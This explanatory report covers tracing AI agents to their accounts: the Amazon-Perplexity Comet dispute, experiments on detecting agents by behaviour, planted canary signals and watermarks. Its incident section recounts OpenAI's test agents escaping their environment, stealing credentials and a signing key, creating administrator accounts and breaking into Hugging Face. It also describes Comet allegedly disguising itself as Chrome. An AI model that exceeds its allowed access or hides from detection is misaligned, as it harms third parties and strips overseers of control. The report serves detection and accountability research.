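All these designs depend on the agent's developer or user agreeing to identify it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. A distinctive user-agent string, the short label a browser sends to each website, would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, but Perplexity declined to use one. Amazon also alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

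Comet's design explains why Amazon wanted a label. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the browser runs on the customer's computer. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon receives requests only from the customer's browser, inside an account the customer has opened. Without a label, Amazon's log would show only the customer's name, like the importer's line with only the finance manager's name.

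Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. On the evidence before the court, the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with them directly (Mondaq, *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*).

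Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in an amended form, which the district judge has narrowed while allowing claims about the agent's use on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

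The appeals court decided whose access it was under a hacking statute. It did not decide whether Amazon could tell that an agent was present, or make customers responsible for everything an agent does in their accounts. Amazon evidently learned that Comet was shopping in its store, and it tried to block the agent by technical means. But a platform can know that its customers use a product without being able to tell which purchases the product made. None of these sources gives the share of Comet's visits that Amazon recognised, or the number of ordinary shoppers it mistook for agents.

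Other developers have chosen to identify their agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can verify that they came from the agent. But an unsigned request could come from a person, an agent whose developer doesn't sign requests, or an agent that is hiding. To tell which, Amazon has to judge from the visitor's behaviour or get records from Perplexity, whose servers received the screenshots and sent the instructions.

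## Experiments on telling an agent's behaviour from a person's

When the importer's finance manager and its AI purchasing agent both use the manager's bank login, the bank, like Amazon, sees only the customer's name. It could still try to tell them apart by how they behave on the page, since software rarely types or moves a mouse the way a person does.

Researchers tested this idea in four experiments published in 2026. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria trained software to recognise seven agents and tell them from people. Kang, Jeong and colleagues did much the same with six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* and added evidence from network traffic. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues checked whether ordinary bot detection catches agents. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues assumed in *Known By Their Actions* that the visitor was an agent and tried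 to work out which AI model was driving it.

| Experiment | Agents | People | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 undergraduates on their own computers | A test website for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, 30 runs each | 30 volunteers on the researchers' laptop | A test website with seven pages |
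| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude, 1,025 sessions | Public recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots | Ten tasks on various sites (agents only) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, 1,050 tasks each | None | Wikipedia and Amazon |

### What a website can observe

A website can include a script that records the time of each key press, click, scroll and mouse movement. Using one, Wang and colleagues found large differences between how people and agents type. People press keys at uneven intervals and often hit the next key before releasing the last one. Three of the agents pasted whole blocks of text, and the others left less than a hundredth of a second between keys on average.

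Mouse movement distinguished agents from people even more clearly. A person's pointer produces a continuous stream of position reports as it crosses the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the button. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Most scrolled for less time than people did, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent scrolled for longer.

Browser attributes, such as screen size, installed fonts and time zone, describe the computer more than whoever is using it. Three of the agents produced identical attributes when they ran on the same Mac. An agent working in the finance manager's own browser would probably produce the same attributes as she does.

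Network traffic has a similar weakness. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the encryption methods it supports and attaches labels called headers to each request. In 89 per cent of its requests, one agent, Browser Use, sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. But Kang and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked nearly identical in their traffic, and that the order of the encryption methods probably depended on the machine running the agent.

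Timing is also useful because an agent pauses while its model generates its next action. In the experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the length and regularity of these pauses were the best clues to which model the agent was using.

### How accurate the detectors were

All four teams trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. The teams report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, each counted equally. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

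Wang and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It scored 0.82 using only browser attributes and 0.999 using behaviour. Kang and colleagues used a related method, Extra Trees, which scored 0.74 using encryption data, 0.79 using headers, 0.85 using request timing and 1.00 using behaviour.

Such high scores partly reflect the test conditions. All 30 of Kang's volunteers used the same laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the laptop instead of human browsing. When the team removed the features most likely to reveal the source, the classifier's score for recognising people from encryption data fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioural score remained perfect, but with only 30 people, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 10 per cent even if the classifier made no mistakes among them.

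Wang and colleagues' classifier also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When they trained it on two of their tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser attributes raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the students used their own computers and the agents ran on different ones, so the attributes may have helped mainly by identifying the machine. They would help much less if the finance manager and the agent used the same computer.

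The same team also tested the free tools of Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. The tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of known bots and had probably identified itself. The other six finished their tasks. This result is a poor guide to what a bank would catch, because the team didn't test Cloudflare's paid products or banks' own fraud systems, and one of the two free controls was meant for programs that collect web pages in bulk.

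### Detectors that had never seen an agent

Choudhary and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to separate people from simulated bots, then tested them on sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. The classifiers had no category for agents, so they labelled each session either human or bot. A simple neural network labelled 39.1 per cent of the agent sessions human, a more complex network called SAINT labelled 34.5 per cent human, and a random forest, which uses decision trees, labelled 30.0 per cent human. XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, labelled none of them human, but the researchers think it relied on coincidental features and might fail elsewhere.

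Three kinds of classifier recognised every agent session in the test data after they were retrained with a third category for agents. The 30 to 39 per cent therefore measures how detectors perform before they are trained on agent sessions, and a bank with good examples of such sessions could do much better.

Two measurements were enough to detect the agents: how often mouse movements were recorded and how much the length of clicks varied. Both reflected how Playwright, the program that carried out Claude's instructions in the browser, generates clicks and movements. The researchers had also built four measurements to capture a rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting that they expected agents to show, but they could remove all four without missing any agents.

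So the classifier had learned to recognise the automation software, not the agent's reasoning. If the importer had an old bookkeeping script that logged in to the bank through Playwright, the classifier might well label it an agent. It might also miss an agent that controlled the computer in some other way. Since the human recordings came from a separate CAPTCHA project, some of the difference between the human and agent data could come from how each set was recorded. The researchers removed measurements related to the task and still found every agent, but this answers only part of the concern.

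Using one measurement alone, the classifier caught every agent, but only because it labelled everyone an agent, so its precision was one third. A vendor who quotes only the share of agents caught could be selling a detector with the same flaw.

### Naming the model

A bank that knew which model was behind an agent would have a better idea of which AI provider to ask for records. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify the model from 41 measurements of each visit, including pauses, click positions and scrolling depth. Across all 14 models, macro F1 was between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. The score of up to 96 per cent in their abstract is for the easiest model to identify, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks.

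This is impressive for such limited evidence, but it would not help an investigator much, because many customers use the same model and knowing its name doesn't reveal the account. The classifier also needed a fairly long visit. Its score averaged 0.27 after 10 recorded events and 0.72 after 100. When the researchers trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on Amazon, or the reverse, it scored only 26 to 30 per cent.

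### Two users in one login

At the importer's bank, human and agent actions are mixed within one session or account, but none of the four experiments included such a mix. Wang and colleagues gave every visitor a separate copy of the website. Kang and colleagues recorded people and agents in separate sessions, and Choudhary and colleagues used data collected the same way. The classifiers learned to label whole visits, each made by one person or one agent.

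Suppose the finance manager logs in, spends five minutes checking balances, and then lets the agent approve one payment. Averages over the whole visit would mostly reflect her behaviour, so a classifier might label the agent's approval as human.

The bank could try to classify each action separately, but accuracy falls when the classifier has less data. In Wang's experiment, the classifier that used both behaviour and browser attributes needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the one that used behaviour alone needed about three minutes, whereas approving a payment may take two clicks. A click with no pointer movement before it is still suspicious by itself.

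People also produce some of the same signs as agents. A password manager fills in a form without key presses, a tap on a touchscreen has no pointer path, and a blind customer with a screen reader may never use a mouse. Students and CAPTCHA solvers are a poor sample for estimating how often a bank would mistake such customers for agents.

Unlike the researchers, the bank has a record of how the finance manager normally behaves. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users, by Crichton and colleagues, which found that people's browsing habits were highly distinctive and changed only slowly over months. An abrupt change halfway through a visit would therefore be better evidence than comparing her behaviour with strangers'. But a colleague at her desk could cause the same change, so the bank would also need signs of automation.

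Researchers could test how well this works by asking volunteers to hand control to an agent and take it back several times within one login. They would record who performed each action and count how many of the person's actions the detector assigned to the agent. Until somebody does this, the decision the importer's bank would have to make has no measured error rate.

The method also depends on having recorded the right data at the time. If the bank kept only records of logins and transfers, nobody can reconstruct the mouse movements after the money has gone.

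### Agents that don't use a browser

Many agents send requests straight to a service's API, the interface it offers to other programs, without ever opening a web page. This leaves no typing, scrolling or mouse movement to record.

The nearest evidence comes from three web crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, which Kang and colleagues included for comparison. The crawlers didn't run the scripts in the pages, so they left no behavioural record, but the classifier still recognised each one from timing, encryption data or headers, with F1 scores of at least 0.98.

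That result probably doesn't apply to AI agents. Each crawler had its own distinctive networking code, while an agent that writes a short program with a common library would look like any other program using that library. The bank could tell that software had made the request, but it already knows that because only software calls an API. To tell the purchasing agent from the importer's accounting package, the bank would need separate credentials or good logs.

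### When agents change

Detectors learn the habits of particular agents, and those habits change. Wang and colleagues recorded the ChatGPT agent pasting text into forms, whereas Kang and colleagues recorded it entering text one character at a time. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, but a detector trained on one set of recordings could easily misclassify the agent in the other. Neither team tested its classifier on later versions of the same agents.

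Changing the software around a model can affect a classifier's accuracy more than changing the model itself. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models through two different programs for controlling a browser. The classifier scored about 0.80 to 0.83 when its training and test data came from the same program, but only 0.10 to 0.21, roughly the level of guessing, when they came from different programs. Training on data from both programs restored most of the accuracy.

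Retraining all 14 models takes about three seconds, but it requires labelled recordings of the new agent, so somebody has to know that the agent exists and be able to run it. That is feasible for a popular product, but less feasible for a purchasing agent that the importer built itself. An interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, warned that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves no shared signature to look for.

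A detector could in principle report that it doesn't recognise a visitor. Lugoloobi's team tested this by leaving one model at a time out of the classifier's training data. The classifier usually did better than chance at spotting the unfamiliar model, but it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks with Seed-2.0-Lite, the model it identified most accurately when trained on it. Deliberate disguise can also lower accuracy, at least until the detector is retrained on disguised examples.

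### Whether the person had authorised it

The importer's main question is whether the finance manager wanted the payment, and even a detector that never made a mistake would not settle it. The detector would show only that the agent acted, as a log line naming the agent does.

Evidence of permission has to come from a separate record, which the finance manager would create when delegating the task. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes a token that ties the agent's identifier and the scope of its task to the person's face, so a checker can later confirm who delegated what. The finance manager gave her agent only a password, which does not record what she allowed it to pay.

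## Experiments on tracing an agent to its provider account

A bank that detects software at work in the importer's account still doesn't know whose software it is. The victim sees what the agent does, but only the AI provider can see the account running it, and the provider doesn't see what the agent does to the victim. Chocron and colleagues propose giving both the same distinctive signal to look for, which they call a canary. Someone puts the canary into material the agent is about to read, and the provider searches its log for the session that read it.

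### How the search works

Victims don't contact the provider themselves. They report the harm to an authority, such as a police unit, that has already registered with the provider, so the provider knows who is asking. The search then has four steps:

1. The authority puts one or more signals into content the agent will read and notes the time.
2. It sends the signals and the time to every participating provider, since it may not know which one hosts the model.
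3. Each provider searches only the sessions that were active around that time.
4. A provider that finds a match either deals with the problem itself, for example by warning the customer, or gives the authority the account details if the law allows it.

Planting the signal is easy if the agent answers messages. In a romance scam, an officer could add the signal to the victim's next reply. If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to place content where it expects the agent to go and record when something reads it. This is simple for an agent that checks the same page every hour and harder for one that is working through a company's staff list. It is hardest when the authority knows only what kind of victim the agent targets.

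The simplest signal is an exact string of text, such as an invented reference number. When the text reached the model unchanged, the researchers found almost every marked conversation this way, with almost no false matches. One random string is therefore enough to trace a principal who isn't trying to hide. The search also takes little computation, because the work depends on how busy the provider was at that moment and not on the size of its whole log. In timed searches of up to 13,000 sessions, searching the numbered word fragments that models process took about half as long as searching letter by letter.

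A signal can also be part of the content's meaning, such as a habit of speech in a conversation or the kind of organisation a web page seems to belong to. The provider needs a classifier to detect such a signal, and an unrelated session may contain it by chance. So the authority plants *k* signals, and the provider reports a match only if it finds at least *m* of them. If *k* is seven and *m* is five, the right session still matches when the classifier misses two signals, while an unrelated session matches only if the classifier finds at least five of the seven in it.

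Such coincidences are more common than a simple calculation suggests. In the security test described below, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of 28 properties in sessions where nobody had planted any. If the properties occurred independently, fewer than 1 per cent of unmarked sessions would show five of the seven properties planted in marked sessions. The measured rate was 3.8 per cent. Properties probably tend to occur in groups, since a page that reads like a wholesaler's will often read like a shop catalogue too. Chocron and colleagues accept that the rates of individual properties can't predict the rate of false matches, and they measure that rate directly.

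### Three tests

The researchers played both the authority and the provider, and tested signals carried by the meaning of text in conversations, web pages and security challenges. For the conversations, a language model wrote 12-message exchanges between a person and an agent, then reworded some of the person's messages to carry the signals. For the web pages, a model rewrote real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the security challenges, an agent had up to 20 steps to break into a small website with a deliberate flaw and find a hidden code, and the signals were on the site's home page.

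| Setting | Material | Unmarked sessions falsely matched | Innocent matches among 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations | 1.5% | about 150 |
| Web pages | 10,000 English-language pages | 10.6% | about 1,060 |
| Security challenges | 15 challenges, with 150 unmarked sessions for measuring false matches | 3.8% | about 380 |

At their chosen thresholds, the researchers recovered about 96 to 97 per cent of marked sessions in the conversation and web tests, and all of them in the security challenges.

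Suppose 10,000 sessions were active when the officer sent the marked reply to the romance scammer, and one of them belongs to the scammer's agent. At a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent, about 150 innocent sessions would match along with the agent's, so any single match has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. A stricter setting lowers the false-match rate to 0.20 per cent, or about 20 innocent sessions, but it detects only 79.0 per cent of marked sessions, so it would miss the agent's session about one time in five. A large provider might have a million active sessions, and the same rates would produce about 15,000 innocent matches, or 2,000 at the stricter setting.

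For this reason, Chocron and colleagues have the provider return a ranked list for its staff to review, and they say the method isn't meant to trigger automatic enforcement. A reviewer could compare the highest-ranked sessions with the messages the victim received, which should rule out most of the sessions quickly. Somebody would have to read the private sessions of customers who did nothing wrong, but that is still far better than acting on the list without review. If each session belonged to a different customer, suspending every match would stop one scammer and cut off about 150 other people.

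The authority could also plant a fresh set of signals and search again. If the two rounds were independent, only about two of the 150 innocent sessions would match in both, while the scammer's session would do so about 93 per cent of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a customer whose conversations resemble the scammer's is likely to match twice.

### What a match proves

A match shows that a session contained the planted content, but not that the session caused the harm. For example, the victim of the romance scam might become suspicious and paste the whole conversation into her own AI assistant to ask whether the man is real. Her session would then contain every signal the officer planted, at nearly the right time. An innocent person's session can also match if their assistant happens to read a marked web page. The authority can reduce the risk by giving each visitor different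 text, but a reviewer still has to check what the session did with that text.

The account may also belong to an intermediary. Many agents reach a model through another company's product, in which case the AI provider has an account for that company but not for the person using the product. The intermediary would have to search its own records to complete the trace.

In the importer's case, the method could help decide between the explanations. Suppose an agent answers email sent to the address that someone gave when opening the wallet. An authority could email that address a unique reference number and ask AI providers to search for it. A match under the importer's API key would point to one of the company's six agents, and the text of the session would probably show which one. A match under a stranger's account would suggest an outsider with the finance manager's password. Neither result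 would be conclusive, since someone could have stolen the API key too.

If no provider found the number, the importer would learn very little. A person may be answering the emails, the agent may use a provider that didn't take part, or it may run on its owner's machine, where the method can't trace it.

### How far the results carry over

The conversation test is large, but a model wrote all the conversations. They are probably more alike than the traffic of a real provider, where customers also write code, translate contracts and discuss their health. Nobody knows whether that variety would make false matches rarer or more common. The marked samples also tended to be longer than the unmarked ones. Longer text gives a classifier more chances to find something, so length alone may explain part of the difference between marked and unmarked sessions.

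In the security test, by contrast, the agent did use tools and choose its own steps, but 3.8 per cent of 150 sessions is only about six, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the reported figure. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed. In that comparison, the strictest setting recovered 72 per cent of marked sessions with 0.1 per cent false matches, and the loosest recovered all of them with 20 per cent false matches.

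Results also seem to depend heavily on which signals the authority uses. An earlier version of the web test used different signals and produced almost no false matches among about 7,000 pages when it required two signals out of five. The later figure was 10.6 per cent, which is a reason not to treat any of these rates as a property of the method itself.

A principal who knows about the method can reduce the share of sessions it recovers, though usually at some cost to the agent's usefulness.

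Timing limits the method more in ordinary cases, because the authority has to reach the agent while it is still working, and many victims report a fraud only after the money has gone. An exact-text signal can partly avoid this problem because it doesn't have to be planted. Chocron and colleagues note that any passage the agent has read will do if it is long enough to be unique in the time window. If a false invoice deceived the importer's purchasing agent, the provider could search for the invoice's wording weeks later, provided it still had the log. This works only if somebody knows what the agent read and roughly when.

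The researchers also say they didn't fully test placing signals where an agent is expected to go next. Their web test shows that a classifier can recognise a marked page, but guessing which page a harmful agent will visit may be harder. They didn't test campaigns that spread the work across several agents or customer accounts, where a match would reveal only one of them.

### Whether a provider would run the search

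The nearest real case involved a person rather than an AI agent, and investigators planted no signal. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a US investigation into websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The sites' administrator told an undercover officer how he used ChatGPT and quoted specific prompts and answers. Investigators then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account behind them, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the warrant covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses.

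At least one provider has apparently traced a piece of text to an account, though Pfefferkorn notes that outsiders don't know how OpenAI searches its logs, how far back it can look or how much work it takes. The case supports searching for exact text, but not for signals carried by meaning, because the provider would have to run a classifier over everyone's sessions to find those and would expect many false matches.

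Existing policies aren't written for requests based on planted signals. OpenAI's policy for government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires enough information "to unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but an authority using planted signals is asking because it can't identify the account. OpenAI had the same rule when it answered the ChatGPT warrant, so a unique piece of text may satisfy it, but a list of 150 candidates presumably wouldn't. OpenAI also normally notifies users before disclosing their data, except when the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider won't alert the principal, so an authority might need a court order to keep the search secret.

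A search through everyone's sessions also resembles a reverse warrant, which starts with an event and requires a company to search its users' records for the people involved. Police have used such warrants to find people who were near a crime or who searched for a particular phrase. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that courts are beginning to rule these broad demands unconstitutional. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that obtaining a person's phone location data from Google is a search, so police need a valid warrant for it. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was specific enough.

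A warrant for a planted reference number should fare better than most reverse warrants, because the number is designed to appear only in one suspect's session. Pfefferkorn contrasts the ChatGPT warrant with a request for everyone who searched for a street address, which might cover an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A search for a loose set of signals carried by meaning is closer to the street-address request, because it could also match uninvolved people. The provider could limit the intrusion by reviewing the candidate accounts itself and disclosing only one it had confirmed, which is another reason not to hand over the raw list.

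### Why watermarks don't identify accounts

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds to the text it generates. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains that a provider that keeps the detection key secret can precisely control how often the test mistakes human writing for a model's. But an ordinary watermark is the same for every customer, so if the romance scammer's messages carry one, the victim learns which model wrote them but can't tell the scammer from the model's other users. Planted signals avoid this problem because they reach the provider's own log, where each session is already attached to an account.

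A provider could give each customer a different watermark. *SAEMark*, a method from 2025, can encode a user identifier in the text, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a test of such tracing with 100,000 users. With the threshold set to flag only one unmarked text in a million, the test identified the right user for half of the marked texts and never named a wrong one. The risk of false accusation was much lower than in Chocron and colleagues' tests, but this result applies only to unaltered text. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) warns against relying on such a watermark alone in high-stakes cases, because editing can affect detection. The provider would also have to mark every customer's output in advance, whereas planted signals affect only the sessions that read them.

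Text watermarks are least useful when the agent does something other than write. A bank transfer, for example, contains an amount and an account number, which leaves little room for a hidden pattern. *AgentMark* (2026) instead hides an identifier in the agent's choices between possible actions. However, an identifier that can be read can perhaps also be forged, and a forged identifier would be worse for an innocent company than a missing one. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, point out that earlier work on agents had studied how to remove these marks but not whether someone could make an agent's actions appear to belong to another owner.

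### Replications and related experiments

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Chocron and colleagues' results, and no AI provider has announced a trial. A provider could run one without exposing any customer to an investigation. Some of its staff would operate an agent under a test account, others would plant signals for it, and an automatic search of live traffic would count how many other sessions matched. That would measure the false-match rate among real users, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

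Other researchers have planted material for agents to find, but for different purposes. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) is about identifying the model behind an attack and the software that runs it, so that an authority would know which provider to ask first. It also describes a system called BlackSea, which plants files that run code on the attacker's own machine. In principle this could reach an agent whose model has no outside provider, but if the attacker is working through a hijacked computer, the code would run on an innocent person's machine.

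*Optional Traps* (2026) tests a way to stop an agent without finding out who owns it. The researchers plant a fake credential that no legitimate program has reason to use. When a client uses it, the defence revokes that client's access. The researchers also measure what happens to a legitimate client on the same system. This could suit the importer, but only if each of its six agents had a separate credential.

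## Incident reports: how real agents were linked to accounts in 2025 and 2026

In the tests of planted signals, the same researchers played both the authority and the AI provider. In July 2026 two real companies, Hugging Face as the victim and OpenAI as the provider, had to connect their records without a planted signal, and they succeeded. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents got out of their closed environment, which OpenAI hadn't intended, and broke into Hugging Face. For several days neither company knew that the other was investigating the same agents.

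### Linking the break-in to OpenAI

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it already knew that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the company by then had a log of more than 17,000 events and thought the agent was built on a framework for security research. It still didn't know which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so it didn't know which provider to ask.

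The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how the two investigations came together.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Announces the break-in | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its research systems and links it to a test run, but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
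| 20 July | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files saved from a third party's storage account, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Reports that an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account appear in its own investigation | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Says publicly that its models were responsible |

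OpenAI discovered the link between the two incidents partly by luck. When it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to get the credentials replaced, it learned that somebody else had already noticed the theft. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. The companies had been in contact since 17 July, but OpenAI had approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

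OpenAI's report says only that the matching credentials meant a shared incident was possible. This caution is justified because the agents used many credentials that people had accidentally left exposed on the internet, where another attacker could also have found them. A match on one of those would be fairly weak evidence. Evidence from a secret taken from inside Hugging Face's systems would be much stronger, but the report's account of 20 July doesn't say which kind the two matching credentials were.

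The hostname, the name of a computer on a network, was more specific. It belonged to a server that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI could also have worked through that server, so the hostname alone didn't prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI also had records of its test runs, which could show whether they were.

The storage account belonged to neither company. OpenAI found it by examining a file that agents had left there during an earlier test run. Its staff saved copies of the account's files before taking them off the public internet. If they had deleted the files without copying them, they might have destroyed the credentials that led them to Hugging Face.

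OpenAI made the link nine days after the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after the public announcement. It had traced earlier trouble inside its own network much faster. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning that network, and staff linked the scanning to the same hacking test but advised that the test could continue. A week later agents overloaded the package server, and investigators found that someone had created an unauthorised user on it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, took the server offline and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI could readily connect activity on its own machines with a test run, but it didn't connect either with an outside victim until it compared records with Hugging Face.

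### The accounts the agents used

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident. It described one as a relay for outgoing traffic and one as storage. The agents had only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in.

| Account | What the agents did with it | How the link became known |
|---|---|---|
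| A user's storage account at a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Kept credentials, data and attack files there from 9 to 13 July | OpenAI examined a file from an earlier test run, and Hugging Face found the same account separately |
| A customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company | Used it to relay traffic and to reach Hugging Face | Modal said that the agent had reached its systems, and OpenAI's August report gave details |
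| Two accounts on services that OpenAI's update doesn't name | Read from them | OpenAI found them while reviewing its models' activity |

OpenAI didn't identify Modal in July. Fortune (2026) reports that Modal told reporters the agent had accessed its systems, and Quartz (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. In its August report, OpenAI clarified that the agents had broken into one customer's application but had not compromised Modal's platform.

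OpenAI's update describes the four accounts as ones that the agents entered with exposed credentials, but the application at Modal didn't require a login. The four also exclude "a few" accounts from other tests and every account at Hugging Face itself. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them where other agents could get them. The agents later took credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud services, code storage and staff messaging. Anyone who wanted to cut off all the agents' access would have needed to know about all of these accounts and credentials.

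All these accounts belonged to people or companies that had not deployed the agents. Hugging Face's login records would have pointed to its own users, and a search based on network addresses might have pointed to Modal's customer. Freezing the storage account would have been a reasonable way to stop the agents from using it, but blaming its owner would have been a mistake. Hugging Face avoided this mistake in its announcement by saying that it didn't know which model was responsible.

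Closing known accounts doesn't always cut off an agent's access. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on its systems. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in shared storage. With that key they could issue themselves new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. If the importer's purchasing agent had copied a key that creates other keys, an investigator could list every login in use that day and still miss the ones the agent could make the next morning.

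OpenAI had also given many of its agents one shared credential for the package server. As with the importer's API key, its use didn't show which agent was responsible. OpenAI removed the credential from new test runs on 5 and 6 July, after the server failed.

### One agent, two models or 1,200 agents

Early accounts of the incident suggested a single intruder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reported on 29 July both that "an autonomous AI agent" had hacked the platform and that two of OpenAI's models had. Four weeks later METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

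These figures count different things, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI named two models, METR counted instances, and Hugging Face saw commands arriving on its servers. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, sorts about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, a temporary environment for running programs. Because the agents shared tools and stolen credentials, hundreds of them could look like one persistent attacker from outside.

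OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another on the package server, and these notes grew into a message board. METR had access to the board, where an investigator could see agents asking for help and passing on credentials. Hugging Face, the victim, lacked that access and would have had to infer how many agents there were from differences in their commands.

Even METR's count covers only part of the activity. METR did the review with Redwood Research, another independent research group, and OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That week includes the break-in, but not the agents that misused Hugging Face accounts in May or those that found the signing key on 19 July. A longer period might well have produced a higher number.

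The number of agents matters more for some purposes than for others. A court looking for someone to hold responsible would identify OpenAI whether there was one agent or 700. OpenAI could stop the attack without identifying each instance, by blocking the whole hacking test and then shutting down the models. An investigator looking for stolen credentials would need more detail about individual agents, since each could have found credentials that it never posted on the board.

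By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had stopped everything running on the family of internal models involved, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version in the family that had been receiving little use. OpenAI owned the models and the computers, and had strong reason to find every version. A bank or court searching for an uncooperative stranger's agents would have far less access to the systems running them.

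### What outsiders found later

In September 2026 an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been using Hugging Face accounts long before July. He concluded that they had hijacked two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way to break in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

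OpenAI had already disclosed some activity from that month in its August report. According to the report, an agent looking for a file it needed for a task used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May. On 26 May, agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository (a storage space for files) on Hugging Face. The researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than the report described. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had found.

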